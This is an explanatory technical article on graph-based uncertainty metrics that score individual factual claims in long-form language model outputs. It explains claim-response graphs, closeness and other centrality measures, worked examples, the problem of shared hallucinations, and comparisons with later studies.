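# Graph-based uncertainty metrics for claims in long-form language model outputs

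## Building a graph of responses and claims

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced Graph Uncertainty, a method for estimating how far a reader can trust each factual claim in a long answer written by a language model. The method samples several answers to the same prompt, lists the separate claims in them, and builds a graph that links each answer to the claims it supports. It then uses a claim's position in the graph to measure confidence in that claim. All the evidence comes from the model's own answers, without a database or search engine.

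The method is meant to address hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false text. Newer models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, on a test of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Leading models differ a lot in this respect. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

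Those rates concern separate questions, where an answer is right or wrong as a whole. A paragraph usually contains both true and false claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write short biographies and graded the text against Wikipedia. GPT-4o got 79% of its claims right. At roughly 25 claims per response, that makes about twenty true claims and five false ones, and a reader can't tell from a score of 0.8 for the whole response which five are false. Scoring each sentence helps only partly, because one sentence often contains several facts, and only 53% of GPT-4o's sentences passed the same grading. Jiang and colleagues therefore score each claim, which they define as the smallest semantically distinct unit of information in the text.

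The graph-based metrics are black-box methods, which use only the text that a model returns. They don't use token probabilities (the likelihood the model assigned to each word fragment) or internal activations, as many existing uncertainty measures do. This restriction reflects how people access the strongest models, through commercial interfaces that take in text and return text. A user can still call the model again, either to repeat the prompt or to ask about an earlier answer.

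### Asking the model, or counting its answers

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked about a claim. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of asking. In the post-hoc version, a separate prompt presents one claim and offers six replies, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". In the in-line version, the model gives each claim a number between 0 and 1 while it splits a response into claims, which adds almost no computation because the splitting has to happen anyway. However, the in-line prompt reserves 1 for obvious facts, such as the roundness of the earth, and 0 for very obscure claims, such as the birthdays of little-known people. Obscure claims can be true, so a model that follows this instruction literally is rating obscurity at least as much as truth.

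The self-consistency score replaces the stated confidence with a count. Sample $N$ responses $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(N)}$ to the same prompt, check whether each one supports the claim $c$, and take the share that do:

$$SC(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r^{(i)} \Rightarrow c\right]$$

The arrow stands for entailment, meaning that the response supports the claim. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when entailment holds and 0 otherwise. If four of five responses support a claim, its score is 0.8.

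The idea started with reasoning problems. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model work through the same problem several times and kept the most common final answer. This is much harder when the answer is a paragraph rather than a number or a letter, because sampled paragraphs rarely match word for word. In 2023 SelfCheckGPT, by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, extended the idea to long answers by checking the sentences of a response against other sampled responses. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto moved from sentences to claims and added a statistical guarantee for the text that remains after filtering. Hashimoto also worked on Graph Uncertainty.

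All of these methods rely on the assumption that a model's correct answers resemble one another while its errors differ. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) plots 30 sampled answers to each of four questions, and the correct answers tend to cluster while the wrong ones tend to scatter. Four questions can only illustrate the assumption, and it can fail. A model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it in every sample, which gives the false claim a perfect score. Graph Uncertainty has the same weakness because it uses the same samples.

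The count has another defect, which Jiang and colleagues set out to repair. With five responses, it can take only six values, so a list of twenty or more claims must contain ties, and the count gives no basis for trusting one tied claim over another. Computing it already requires judging whether each response supports each claim, but the count records only how many responses support a claim. A graph can also record which ones do.

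### From sampled text to a graph

The claim-response graph is bipartite, with responses and claims as its two kinds of node and every edge joining a response to a claim. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the same model wrote the responses for a given graph and then processed them. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

**Sampling.** The model answers the prompt once at temperature 0 and the remaining times at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely next token at each step, while at temperature 1 it samples from its probability distribution, so repeated calls give different text.

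Jiang and colleagues prompt the model to break each response into the smallest possible self-contained facts, without repetition. Earlier self-consistency methods typically extract claims only from the temperature-0 response and check them against the other responses. Jiang and colleagues extract claims from five responses, so the list also includes facts that are not in the temperature-0 response.

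**Merging.** Five responses to one prompt overlap heavily, and the graph needs each fact once. The model merges the lists one at a time. Write $\mathcal{C}_{r_i}$ for the claims from response $i$ and $\mathcal{M}$ for the merging step. Then

$$\mathcal{C}^{(1)} = \mathcal{C}_{r_1}, \qquad \mathcal{C}^{(i)} = \mathcal{M}\left(\mathcal{C}^{(i-1)}, \mathcal{C}_{r_i}\right)$$

At each step, the model checks each claim on the new list against the existing list. It adds the claim if no statement already there entails or mentions it, and discards it otherwise. The claims on the list after the fifth response is processed become the $M$ claim nodes.

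To link responses to claims, the model takes each response as context and outputs yes or no for whether that response supports each claim. Each yes becomes an edge between the response and the claim.

The graph contains either 5 or 10 responses. In the larger version, the five additional responses receive edges but contribute no claims, so a fact that appears only in them never enters the graph. In a typical experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected over 2,000 claims from 100 entities, or at least 20 per prompt, so one graph with ten responses requires about 200 yes-or-no questions. Bouchard and colleagues merged claims from all their samples and got about three times as many distinct claims as a single response contains. By their count, a graph with ten sampled responses takes about 31 model calls in addition to the original response, compared with 11 for a plain self-consistency score.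 This count includes sampling, decomposing and merging, but not the entailment checks.

Suppose three responses describe Billy Snedden, the Australian politician in Jiang and colleagues' example. All three include the claim that he served in Parliament. The first adds that he came from Perth, and the second that he came from Melbourne. The third omits his birthplace but mentions that he led the Liberal Party.

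| Claim | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Self-consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snedden sat in the Australian Parliament | edge | edge | edge | 1 |
| Snedden came from Perth | edge | none | none | 1/3 |
| Snedden came from Melbourne | none | edge | none | 1/3 |
| Snedden led the Liberal Party | none | none | edge | 1/3 |

A claim's self-consistency score is its number of edges divided by $N$. The older method therefore uses the simplest measure of a node's position in the graph, and the new method can compute others without further calls to the model.

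### Errors on the way to the graph

Each of these operations is a language model following a prompt, and each can fail in its own way.

Splitting a response into claims can remove context that a claim needs to be understood. For example, "He resigned the following year" may be clear in a biography, but in a list of claims nothing identifies the person or the year. A checker comparing it with another response has to guess what it refers to.

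Bouchard and colleagues measured how often this happens in their own pipeline. Two members of the team read 410 claims from 15 responses, three of them biographies and the rest about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They found that 409 claims were faithful to the response they came from, 13 needed surrounding context to make sense, and the decomposition had missed three claims. These results are good, but the decomposition ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than any that Jiang and colleagues used, and GPT-3.5-turbo may well have done worse. The check also covered only decomposition. Merging and linking look harder, because both require comparing texts that express the same thing in different words.

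Merging can leave duplicates. If the model fails to merge two wordings of the same fact, both become nodes, probably with nearly the same edges. This doesn't lower either node's self-consistency score, but the fact counts twice in any measure that uses the rest of the graph, which shifts the scores of other claims too.

A subtler problem is that the merging prompt tests entailment in only one direction. Suppose the first response yields "Snedden entered Parliament in 1955" and the second yields "Snedden sat in Parliament". The first claim entails the second, so the merging step discards the second. A response that mentions Parliament without a year should then get no edge to the remaining claim, even though it agrees with most of that claim's content. If the responses had come in the opposite order, both claims would have stayed on the list. The set of nodes therefore depends partly on the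 order of merging, which is unrelated to whether the claims are true.

Wrong entailment verdicts affect the scores most directly, because each one changes a claim's self-consistency score by $1/N$, which is 0.2 with five responses and 0.1 with ten. The linking prompt also contains no instruction to ignore outside knowledge, so a model that learned a claim in training might answer yes for a response that never mentions it. Since the same model wrote the responses, such errors could favour the claims it is already prone to produce.

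### Missing edges and missing relations

Even a graph with no errors does not distinguish contradiction from omission, because the linking question allows only yes or no, and both cases get a no. In the Snedden table, the Perth claim has no edge to Response 2, which contradicts it, or to Response 3, which does not mention the birthplace.

This loss matters because contradicting a claim and omitting it are different kinds of evidence. At least one of the two birthplaces must be false, whereas the claim about the Liberal Party is true and two responses omit it. Yet all three claims score 1/3. Each is connected to only one response, and that response's only other edge is to the claim about Parliament. Swapping any two of these responses along with their claims leaves the graph unchanged, so any score that depends only on the graph's structure must be the same for all three claims.

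Bouchard and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a claim's score should fall when a sampled response omits it. They used an inference model, a smaller network that sorts pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, to score claims against sampled responses. One score averaged the probability that the response entails the claim, so omissions lowered it. Another averaged the probability that the response does not contradict the claim, so omissions did not lower it. The entailment score separated true claims from false ones better in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On average, then, facts a model has learned well seem to appear in its responses more regularly than details it makes up. Part of the gap could also come from the inference model, since such models have trouble with long texts and may overlook contradictions. Even if penalizing omissions helps on average,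 it will tend to lower the scores of true but minor details.

The graph also has no edges between claims. "Snedden lost the party leadership in 1975" can be true only if Snedden held the leadership, but the graph represents these two claims as separate nodes that share some responses. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their decomposition assumes that claims can be separated from their context and from each other, and they leave dependent claims to future work.

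Later methods account for dependence between claims. *IUQ* (2026) lowers the confidence in claims that follow an inconsistent claim in the same response. The study compared several ways of spreading this effect, and an exponentially decaying weight gave the best results. The method still scores each claim, but it assumes that errors carry forward through the text.

*GAUSS* (ICML 2026) argues that bipartite graphs ignore the explicit dependencies among facts within a paragraph. It builds a separate graph for each response instead of one for all of them, with facts as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It then aligns the graph of one response, the anchor, with the graph of each alternative response and computes the mismatch. The expected mismatch is the uncertainty. It rises when responses state different facts or connect the same facts differently. The claim-response graph cannot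 capture the second kind of difference. Sensitivity to that difference may also be a drawback, since two accurate answers can organise their material differently.

Across several datasets and models, *GAUSS* identified answers likely to contain factual errors better than existing approaches did. However, it produces only a single score for the anchor response. Jiang and colleagues wanted a score for removing claims, and a high *GAUSS* score does not identify which claims to remove, though it is a reason to check the whole answer.

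## Turning a claim's place in the graph into a confidence score

Once the graph is built, scoring its claims takes only arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues borrowed centrality measures from social network analysis, where researchers use them to find important or well-connected people. No theory predicted which measure would best indicate whether a claim is true, so the team compared several.

Let $V$ be the set of all $N + M$ nodes, and let $A_{vu}$ equal 1 if an edge joins nodes $v$ and $u$ and 0 otherwise. Degree centrality counts a node's edges:

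$$C_D(v) = \sum_{u \in V} A_{vu}$$

For a claim, this is the number $k$ of responses that support it, which equals $N$ times its self-consistency score. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) defines a softer version that averages the probability of entailment across responses instead of counting yes answers. Two such averages will rarely be equal, so this version should avoid most ties without using the rest of the graph.

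Betweenness centrality rewards claims that connect parts of the graph. Let $p_{ij}$ be the number of shortest paths between nodes $i$ and $j$, and let $p_{ij}(v)$ be the number of those that pass through $v$. Adding up over all pairs of other nodes gives

$$\text{Betweenness}(v) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} p_{ij}(v) / p_{ij}$$

A claim that appears in only one response has a single edge, so no path between two other nodes runs through it and its betweenness is zero. Betweenness therefore does not break the tie among these claims, which form the lowest group.

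Eigenvector centrality depends on the scores of a node's neighbours. With $x_v$ as the score of node $v$,

$$\lambda x_v = \sum_{u} A_{vu} x_u$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. A claim scores high if high-scoring responses support it, and a response scores high if it contains high-scoring claims. The definition is circular, but in a connected graph it has one positive solution, up to scale.

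PageRank imagines a walker who follows a random edge with probability $d$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's score $\pi_v$ is the share of time the walker spends there. With $k_u$ as the degree of node $u$,

$$\pi_v = d \sum_{u} \frac{A_{vu}\, \pi_u}{k_u} + \frac{1-d}{N+M}$$

Dividing by $k_u$ splits each response's score equally among its claims, so a claim gets a larger share from a response with few claims than from an equally central response with many.

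Closeness centrality, the measure that Jiang and colleagues came to prefer, is the reciprocal of a node's average distance to all the others. With $d(v,u)$ as the number of edges on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$, its value in a connected graph is

$$C_C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u \in V} d(v,u)}$$

### A worked example

In this example, there are four responses and six claims. Response $r_1$ supports claims a, b, c and d, $r_2$ supports a, b and c, $r_3$ supports a, b and e, and $r_4$ supports a and f. The table gives each claim's scores, with eigenvector centrality scaled so that claim a gets 1.

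| Claim | Self-consistency | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 9/14 | 18.67 | 1 | 0.157 |
| b | 0.75 | 9/18 | 4.67 | 0.87 | 0.116 |
| c | 0.5 | 9/22 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.081 |
| d | 0.25 | 9/24 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| e | 0.25 | 9/26 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| f | 0.25 | 9/28 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.056 |

All the measures agree on a, b and c but differ on the three claims that appear once. Closeness and eigenvector centrality put d first because it appears in the longest response, alongside three other claims. PageRank puts f first because $r_4$ splits its score between f and only one other claim. So using more of the graph doesn't settle which of the tied claims to trust, because reasonable measures can rank them differently.

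The closeness values are easy to check by hand. For example, claim d is one step from $r_1$ and three steps from each of the other three responses. It is two steps from a, b and c, which share $r_1$ with it, and four steps from e and f. The distances add up to $1 + 9 + 6 + 8 = 24$.

The same reasoning works for any graph in which every response supports some common claim, as they all support a here. Paths through that claim put a limit on every distance. A claim with degree $k$ is 1 step from the $k$ responses that support it and 3 steps from the other $N-k$. If $s$ other claims share at least one response with it, it is 2 steps from those and 4 steps from the remaining $M-1-s$. Adding these up gives

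$$\sum_{u} d(v,u) = k + 3(N-k) + 2s + 4(M-1-s) = 3N + 4(M-1) - 2(k+s)$$

Within one graph, $N$ and $M$ are fixed, so closeness ranks claims by $k+s$. The self-consistency score uses only $k$. The extra information is $s$, the number of other claims that a claim appears alongside. (A universal claim isn't strictly necessary. The formula also holds if every pair of responses shares at least one claim.)

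Some claims still tie, such as the three single-response claims in the Snedden example. Two claims that appear only in the same response always have the same $k$ and $s$.

### What the formula rewards

This definition has two consequences, though neither is a finding of Jiang and colleagues. First, closeness can rank a claim above one that appears in more responses, as well as break ties. A claim that appears once, in a response with ten other claims, has $k+s = 11$. A claim that appears in two short responses, alongside four other claims in total, has $k+s = 6$ and ranks lower, even though its self-consistency score is twice as high. Second, closeness favours claims from long responses. That seems helpful if responses are long because the model knows the subject, but harmful if they are long because the model is inventing details.

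Bouchard and colleagues added two measures that also favor claims from longer responses. Harmonic centrality sums the reciprocals of a claim's distances to the other nodes. In a graph with a universal claim, each supporting response adds $2/3$ to the score and each companion claim adds $1/4$, whereas closeness gives them equal weight. Direct support counts for more, but the claim with ten companions still scores higher than the one with two supporting responses. Laplacian centrality is the proportional drop in the graph's Laplacian energy (the sum of the squared eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix) when the node is removed. If two claims each appear once, the one in the longer response again scores higher.

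The other consequence is that when claims from many prompts are ranked together, heavy overlap among a graph's responses raises all its claims, including the false ones. Suppose two prompts each produce a graph with 5 responses and 21 claims, and each graph contains a claim that two responses support. In the first graph, those two responses contain 18 of the other 20 claims between them, which gives the claim a closeness of 25/55, or 0.45. In the second, they contain only 6, which gives 25/79, or 0.32. Both claims have a self-consistency score of 0.4. Jiang and colleagues pooled the claims from all their sampled entities before comparing scores with labels, so this effect may contribute to their results.

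This effect may well be useful, since heavy overlap can mean that the model knows the subject. Bouchard and colleagues averaged closeness over the claims in each biography and found that, across five models, its correlation with the share of true claims ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. But averaging plain entailment scores gave 0.56 to 0.73, so closeness added little as a measure of whole responses. Their version of closeness divides the smallest possible sum of distances by the actual sum, so a universal claim always gets 1. The top score therefore doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but overlap still affects the scores of other claims. In the worked example, f gets 0.5 although only a quarter of the responses support it, so the score can't be read as a probability.

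### Disconnected graphs

Sometimes a response shares no claims with the others, for instance because the model wrote about a different person with the same name. The graph then splits into components with no path between them. Ignoring the unreachable nodes would give a claim in a tiny component too high a score, because it is very close to the few nodes it can reach.

Jiang and colleagues use a correction by Stanley Wasserman and Katherine Faust, which multiplies closeness within the component by the share of other nodes that are reachable. If $n$ is the number of nodes in the component, the version in NetworkX's *closeness_centrality*, a function in a widely used Python library, is

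$$C_{WF}(v) = \frac{n-1}{|V|-1} \cdot \frac{n-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

where the sum covers only reachable nodes. The formula printed in Jiang and colleagues' list of centrality measures is different:

$$\frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)} \cdot \frac{|V|}{|V_v|}$$

Here $|V_v|$ is the size of the component. The second factor appears to be inverted, since it grows as the component shrinks. If we change the worked example so that $r_4$ supports only f, NetworkX's formula scores f at 0.11 and a at 0.49, while the printed formula scores f at 45 and a at 1.02. The printed formula would therefore make f, the claim from the outlying response, the most trusted claim in the graph.

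*GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026), which extends the claim-response graph, has the numerator and denominator of the second factor in the right places but still uses the size of the whole graph in the first numerator. With plain distances, f would score 1.8 and a would score 0.65, so their order is still wrong.

The error in Jiang and colleagues' printed formula probably didn't affect their results. They computed every centrality with NetworkX, which applies the Wasserman–Faust correction by default. In a connected graph, the factor is 1 in both versions. Anyone who reimplements the method should use NetworkX's version rather than the printed formula.

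### Why companions might matter

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that false claims lie farther from other claims. They measured the distances between pairs of claims in graphs built with GPT-3.5-turbo for FActScore, a set of prompts asking for biographies. Pairs of true claims were closest together, and the distances grew when one or both claims were false. They took this to suggest that fewer responses entail false claims and that false claims appear less often alongside the majority.

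This fits the results but doesn't show how much closeness itself adds. A claim that more responses support will usually appear alongside more other claims too, so false claims would lie farther away even if $s$ added no information beyond $k$.

A second experiment, also with GPT-3.5-turbo on FActScore, comes closer to testing $s$ itself. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of responses from which they extracted claims, but evaluated the same set of claims each time. Closeness separated true claims from false ones better when they extracted claims from more responses. With the same responses in the graph, adding claim nodes doesn't change which responses support an existing claim, so $k$ stays the same and the gain must come from the claim's companions.

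That result also affects a later comparison in *SeSE* (2025), which scores claims by structural entropy. *SeSE* arranges the nodes of the claim-response graph into a hierarchy of communities and measures how uncertain it is that a random walk will reach each claim. Claims at the edge of the graph get high uncertainty. This score beat closeness and three other centralities in *SeSE*'s tests, but the tests used only claims from the temperature-0 response, the setup that gives closeness the least information.

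Closeness first appeared in *Claim-level Uncertainty Estimation through Graph*, a 2024 Stanford course project by Jiang that tried to combine the graph with the model's stated confidence. Jiang compared three ways of measuring the distance between nodes. The first counted the steps between them. The second summed 1 minus the stated confidence at each node along the shortest path, so a path through doubtful claims became longer. The third added the first two together.

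The tests used 40 entities from the FActScore dataset and 40 from PopQA, which covers a wider range of subjects. The table gives the AUROC for graphs with five responses. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one.

| Distance | GPT-3.5, FActScore | GPT-4, FActScore | GPT-3.5, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
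| Verbalized confidence | 0.884 | 0.800 | 0.621 | 0.505 |
| Combined | 0.920 | 0.862 | 0.704 | 0.601 |

The combined distance helped a little on FActScore but made GPT-4's results much worse on PopQA, probably because GPT-4's stated confidence carried almost no information there. Used alone, without a graph, that confidence scored 0.517, barely better than chance. The later NeurIPS paper kept only the number of steps in its distance.

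### False claims that every response repeats

If a false claim appears in every response, it has $k = N$ and $s = M-1$, which gives it the highest closeness in the graph. Yi and colleagues call such claims "shared hallucinations", and these are their main objection to Graph Uncertainty.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the problem with short questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's temperature-0 answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance, for self-consistent ones.

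If these results carry over to long answers, consistency should become less useful as models improve, because the errors that remain will be the ones repeated across samples. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this on trivia questions, where the best consistency score had an AUROC of 0.81 for the small Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o. Chauhan tested only short answers but expects the same split within long ones, where a biography might repeat a common misconception in every sample while its invented dates vary.

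Yi and colleagues address this by adding trusted documents to the graph, on the same side as the responses, with edges to the claims they entail. Edges from documents have the lowest weight, followed by edges from responses to claims that a document supports, then edges to other claims, and finally edges to claims that contradict a document. They then calculate closeness from the total weight of a path instead of its number of steps, so repetition alone no longer makes a claim central.

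Yi and colleagues tested *GRACE* on 100 research papers, starting with each paper's abstract and introduction as the trusted documents. *GRACE* counts claims with high closeness as grounded. A language model with access to the full paper provided the reference labels. Of the 1,741 claims that *GRACE* marked as grounded, 42 (2.4%) were hallucinations. It kept 85.5% of hallucinated claims out of that group. These figures cover hallucinations of every kind, so they don't measure how well it handles the repeated ones. *GRACE* also treats all its documents as equally reliable, which Yi and colleagues list as a limitation. Unlike the original method, it depends on outside sources.

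Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) broaden the objection in *Position*. They argue that mainstream uncertainty methods for language models, including Graph Uncertainty, are unsupervised clustering because they measure how tightly a model's outputs group together, which doesn't show whether the group is right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude from experiments that detection techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

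Graph Uncertainty is only loosely a clustering method, because closeness centrality doesn't divide claims into groups. Chen and colleagues' detailed argument concerns graphs that link responses to one another by similarity, where certain eigenvalues estimate the number of distinct meanings. The objection still applies to Graph Uncertainty, because no score computed from the claim-response graph uses evidence from outside the model.

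A defender can answer that the link between consistency and truth is an empirical question, which Jiang and colleagues tested against labels based on Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate an average such as AUROC, which hides the confident errors that do the most harm. They prefer to measure how many errors a method catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. That standard is fair for medical or legal use, but it gives less reason to reject a method meant to remove some of the false claims from a paragraph.

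The objection applies equally to the self-consistency score, which also ranks a claim found in every response highest. Any advantage closeness has over self-consistency must come from how it ranks claims found in only some of the responses.

A model's internal activations may contain evidence that a repeated claim is false. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result while its activations still indicate uncertainty. A black-box method can't read activations, but it can use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The claim-response graph can include responses from more than one model, so adding a few from another developer's model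 would be an easy way to make many of these claims less central. It would not help with misconceptions that both models learned from the same text.

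## How well the scores separate true claims from false ones

Jiang and colleagues tested whether central claims are more often true, using 100 entities from FActScore and 100 from PopQA. They tested three models on each dataset, with graphs of either 5 or 10 responses, for a total of twelve settings.

GPT-4-Turbo labelled each claim true, false or subjective by checking it against the matching Wikipedia article. The subjective label also covered claims that the article could not settle. Jiang and colleagues dropped all claims with this label, and left out entities with no Wikipedia page or a page under 1,500 characters. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they remove the most obscure subjects, about which models probably make up the most.

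### Two measures, and what ties do to them

The first measure is AUROC, where each tied pair of a true and a false claim counts as half. A random ranking gets 0.5.

The second metric, AUPRC-Negative, measures how well low scores identify false claims. Computing it involves flagging claims as false one at a time, from the lowest score to the highest. At each step, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims flagged so far. AUPRC-Negative is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ranking gets a value roughly equal to the share of false claims in the data, so the same value can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

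The six-claim example from the previous section shows how ties affect both measures. Suppose claims e and f are false and the other four are true, which gives eight true–false pairs. Self-consistency orders six pairs correctly but ties d with both false claims, so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Because d, e and f share the lowest score, they have to be flagged together, which gives an AUPRC-Negative of 0.67. Closeness ranks d above e and f, so it scores 1 on both measures. PageRank ranks d below them and does worse than self-consistency, with an AUROC of 0.75 and an AUPRC-Negative of 0.58.

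More generally, let $t$ be the share of true–false pairs that self-consistency ties, and let $q$ be the probability that a new score orders such a pair correctly. If the new score leaves all other pairs alone, the tied pairs contribute $tq$ to the AUROC instead of $t/2$, so

$$\Delta \text{AUROC} = t\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fifth of the pairs of one true and one false claim are tied, and the new score ranks three quarters of those correctly, AUROC rises by 0.05. AUPRC-Negative can rise by more, because many of the ties are among claims that only one response supports, and those claims are flagged first.

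### What Jiang and colleagues found

The paper compares the centralities with five baselines. Two are the in-line and post-hoc versions of verbalized confidence. The third, P(True), asks the model ten times whether a claim is true and takes the share of "True" answers. The other two are the self-consistency score alone and that score added to post-hoc confidence. The table gives AUROC followed by AUPRC-Negative for FActScore with five responses.

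| Score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.835, 0.726 | 0.812, 0.651 | 0.801, 0.712 |
| Self-consistency plus verbalized confidence | 0.870, 0.781 | 0.827, 0.670 | 0.817, 0.739 |
| Closeness | 0.892, 0.848 | 0.843, 0.733 | 0.857, 0.837 |

Closeness scored highest on both measures in all twelve settings. In-line confidence was little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57, and post-hoc confidence scored between 0.62 and 0.75.

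The other centralities did much worse than closeness. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality had a lower AUROC than plain self-consistency in every setting, and PageRank beat it in only two. The evidence therefore favours closeness specifically, and using more of the graph often made the ranking of claims worse. Later papers have largely accepted these results. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that closeness performs best, and *IUQ* uses closeness as its only centrality baseline.

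The abstract reports an average relative gain of 6.8% in AUPRC. The published results work out to an average gain of 6.8 percentage points in AUPRC-Negative for closeness over self-consistency plus verbalized confidence. That is about 10% in relative terms, so "relative" looks like a mistake. The average gain is 9.3 points over self-consistency alone and 6.4 points over the best baseline in each setting. The AUROC gains are much smaller, at 3.6 points over self-consistency alone and 2.2 points over self-consistency plus verbalized confidence.

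Jiang and colleagues also report p-values far below 0.05 for every comparison, but these add little evidence. They resampled the data many times and ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the paired results, which with enough resamples gives a tiny p-value whenever most resamples favour one method. The consistency across settings is better evidence, although the larger graphs reuse the responses in the smaller ones, so there are closer to six independent settings than twelve.

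If much of closeness's advantage over self-consistency comes from breaking ties, that advantage should shrink when more responses give the self-consistency score more possible values. The average AUROC gap does fall, from 0.043 with five responses to 0.030 with ten, and the gap in AUPRC-Negative falls from 0.107 to 0.078. Similarly, adding verbalized confidence to self-consistency raised AUROC in all six settings with five responses but in only four of six with ten. Extra responses also make the self-consistency score less noisy, though, so ties may not be the whole explanation.

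The combined baseline doesn't isolate the effect of ties either. With five responses, one more supporting response and one step up the confidence scale each add 0.2 to the sum, so a claim with two supporting responses and an "Almost certain" rating outranks one with four supporting responses and a "Less than even" rating. Jiang and colleagues don't report a cleaner control, which would rank claims by self-consistency and use closeness only to break ties.

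### Natural Questions

On a third dataset, Natural Questions, the AUROC gain nearly disappeared. Closeness had a higher AUROC than self-consistency in three of six settings and a lower one in the other three, with an average difference below 0.001. Its AUPRC-Negative was higher in all six, by 3.5 points on average.

Jiang and colleagues put these results in an appendix because GPT-4-Turbo wrongly marked true claims as false more often on this dataset. These labelling errors probably aren't enough to explain the missing gain. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the claims labelled false are ordinary true claims, every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 and the difference between two scores is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. Self-consistency still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75, so the labels were still fairly informative, and a real gain of three or four points should have been visible.

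Verbalized confidence did even worse. For two of the three models, post-hoc confidence scored below chance, and adding it to self-consistency cut AUROC by 0.10 to 0.14. The prompt may partly explain this, since it introduces every claim as possible information "about a person", which suits biographies better than search questions.

### A graded count does as well

The most thorough later comparison, by Bouchard and colleagues, used 500 biography prompts from FActScore and 400 new prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each gave one original response and ten sampled ones per prompt.

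The main alternative tested against the graph was the average entailment probability, a graded form of self-consistency. Its AUROC was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. It also had the highest AUPRC in all ten, usually by 0.01 or 0.02.

The AUROC comparison favors the graph metrics because it compares the entailment score with whichever of five centralities did best in each setting. Even so, the best centrality was ahead by only 0.002 on average. Closeness and harmonic centrality did best on biographies, while PageRank did slightly better than the others on the science and geography prompts.

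The next table averages the results over the five models. It also includes expected calibration error (ECE; lower is better), which groups claims by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of true claims.

| Score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entailment probability | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
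| Closeness | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| PageRank | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The AUPRC figures in the two studies are probably not comparable. Bouchard and colleagues report values as high as 0.90, against 0.85 for closeness in the first table, but they appear to treat true claims as the class to detect. Their weakest scores, with an AUROC just above 0.5, have an AUPRC close to the share of true claims, as a random ranking would if true claims were the target. Because most claims are true, a random ranking gets a much higher AUPRC when the target is true claims than when it is false ones.

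### Why the two studies disagree

Bouchard and colleagues left out degree centrality because they considered it equivalent to their entailment score. But degree centrality counts yes-or-no judgments, so it gives many claims the same score, which the finer-grained entailment score does not. Closeness centrality outperformed degree centrality in the original study but did not outperform the entailment score in theirs, which suggests that much of the original gain came from ordering claims that degree centrality had tied. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing all three measures on the same graphs.

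The studies also scored different claims. Jiang and colleagues scored every claim from five responses, including many that appeared in only one. Bouchard and colleagues seem to have scored only the claims in the original response. They report 7,972 objective claims for Llama 4's 500 biographies, or about 16 each. That model's biographies average about 22 claims before the subjective ones are removed, while the merged list for one prompt contains about 60. Excluding claims that appear only in other samples removes many one-off claims and many of the ties that closeness is good at breaking. This exclusion may also explain why AUROC is lower throughout the later study.

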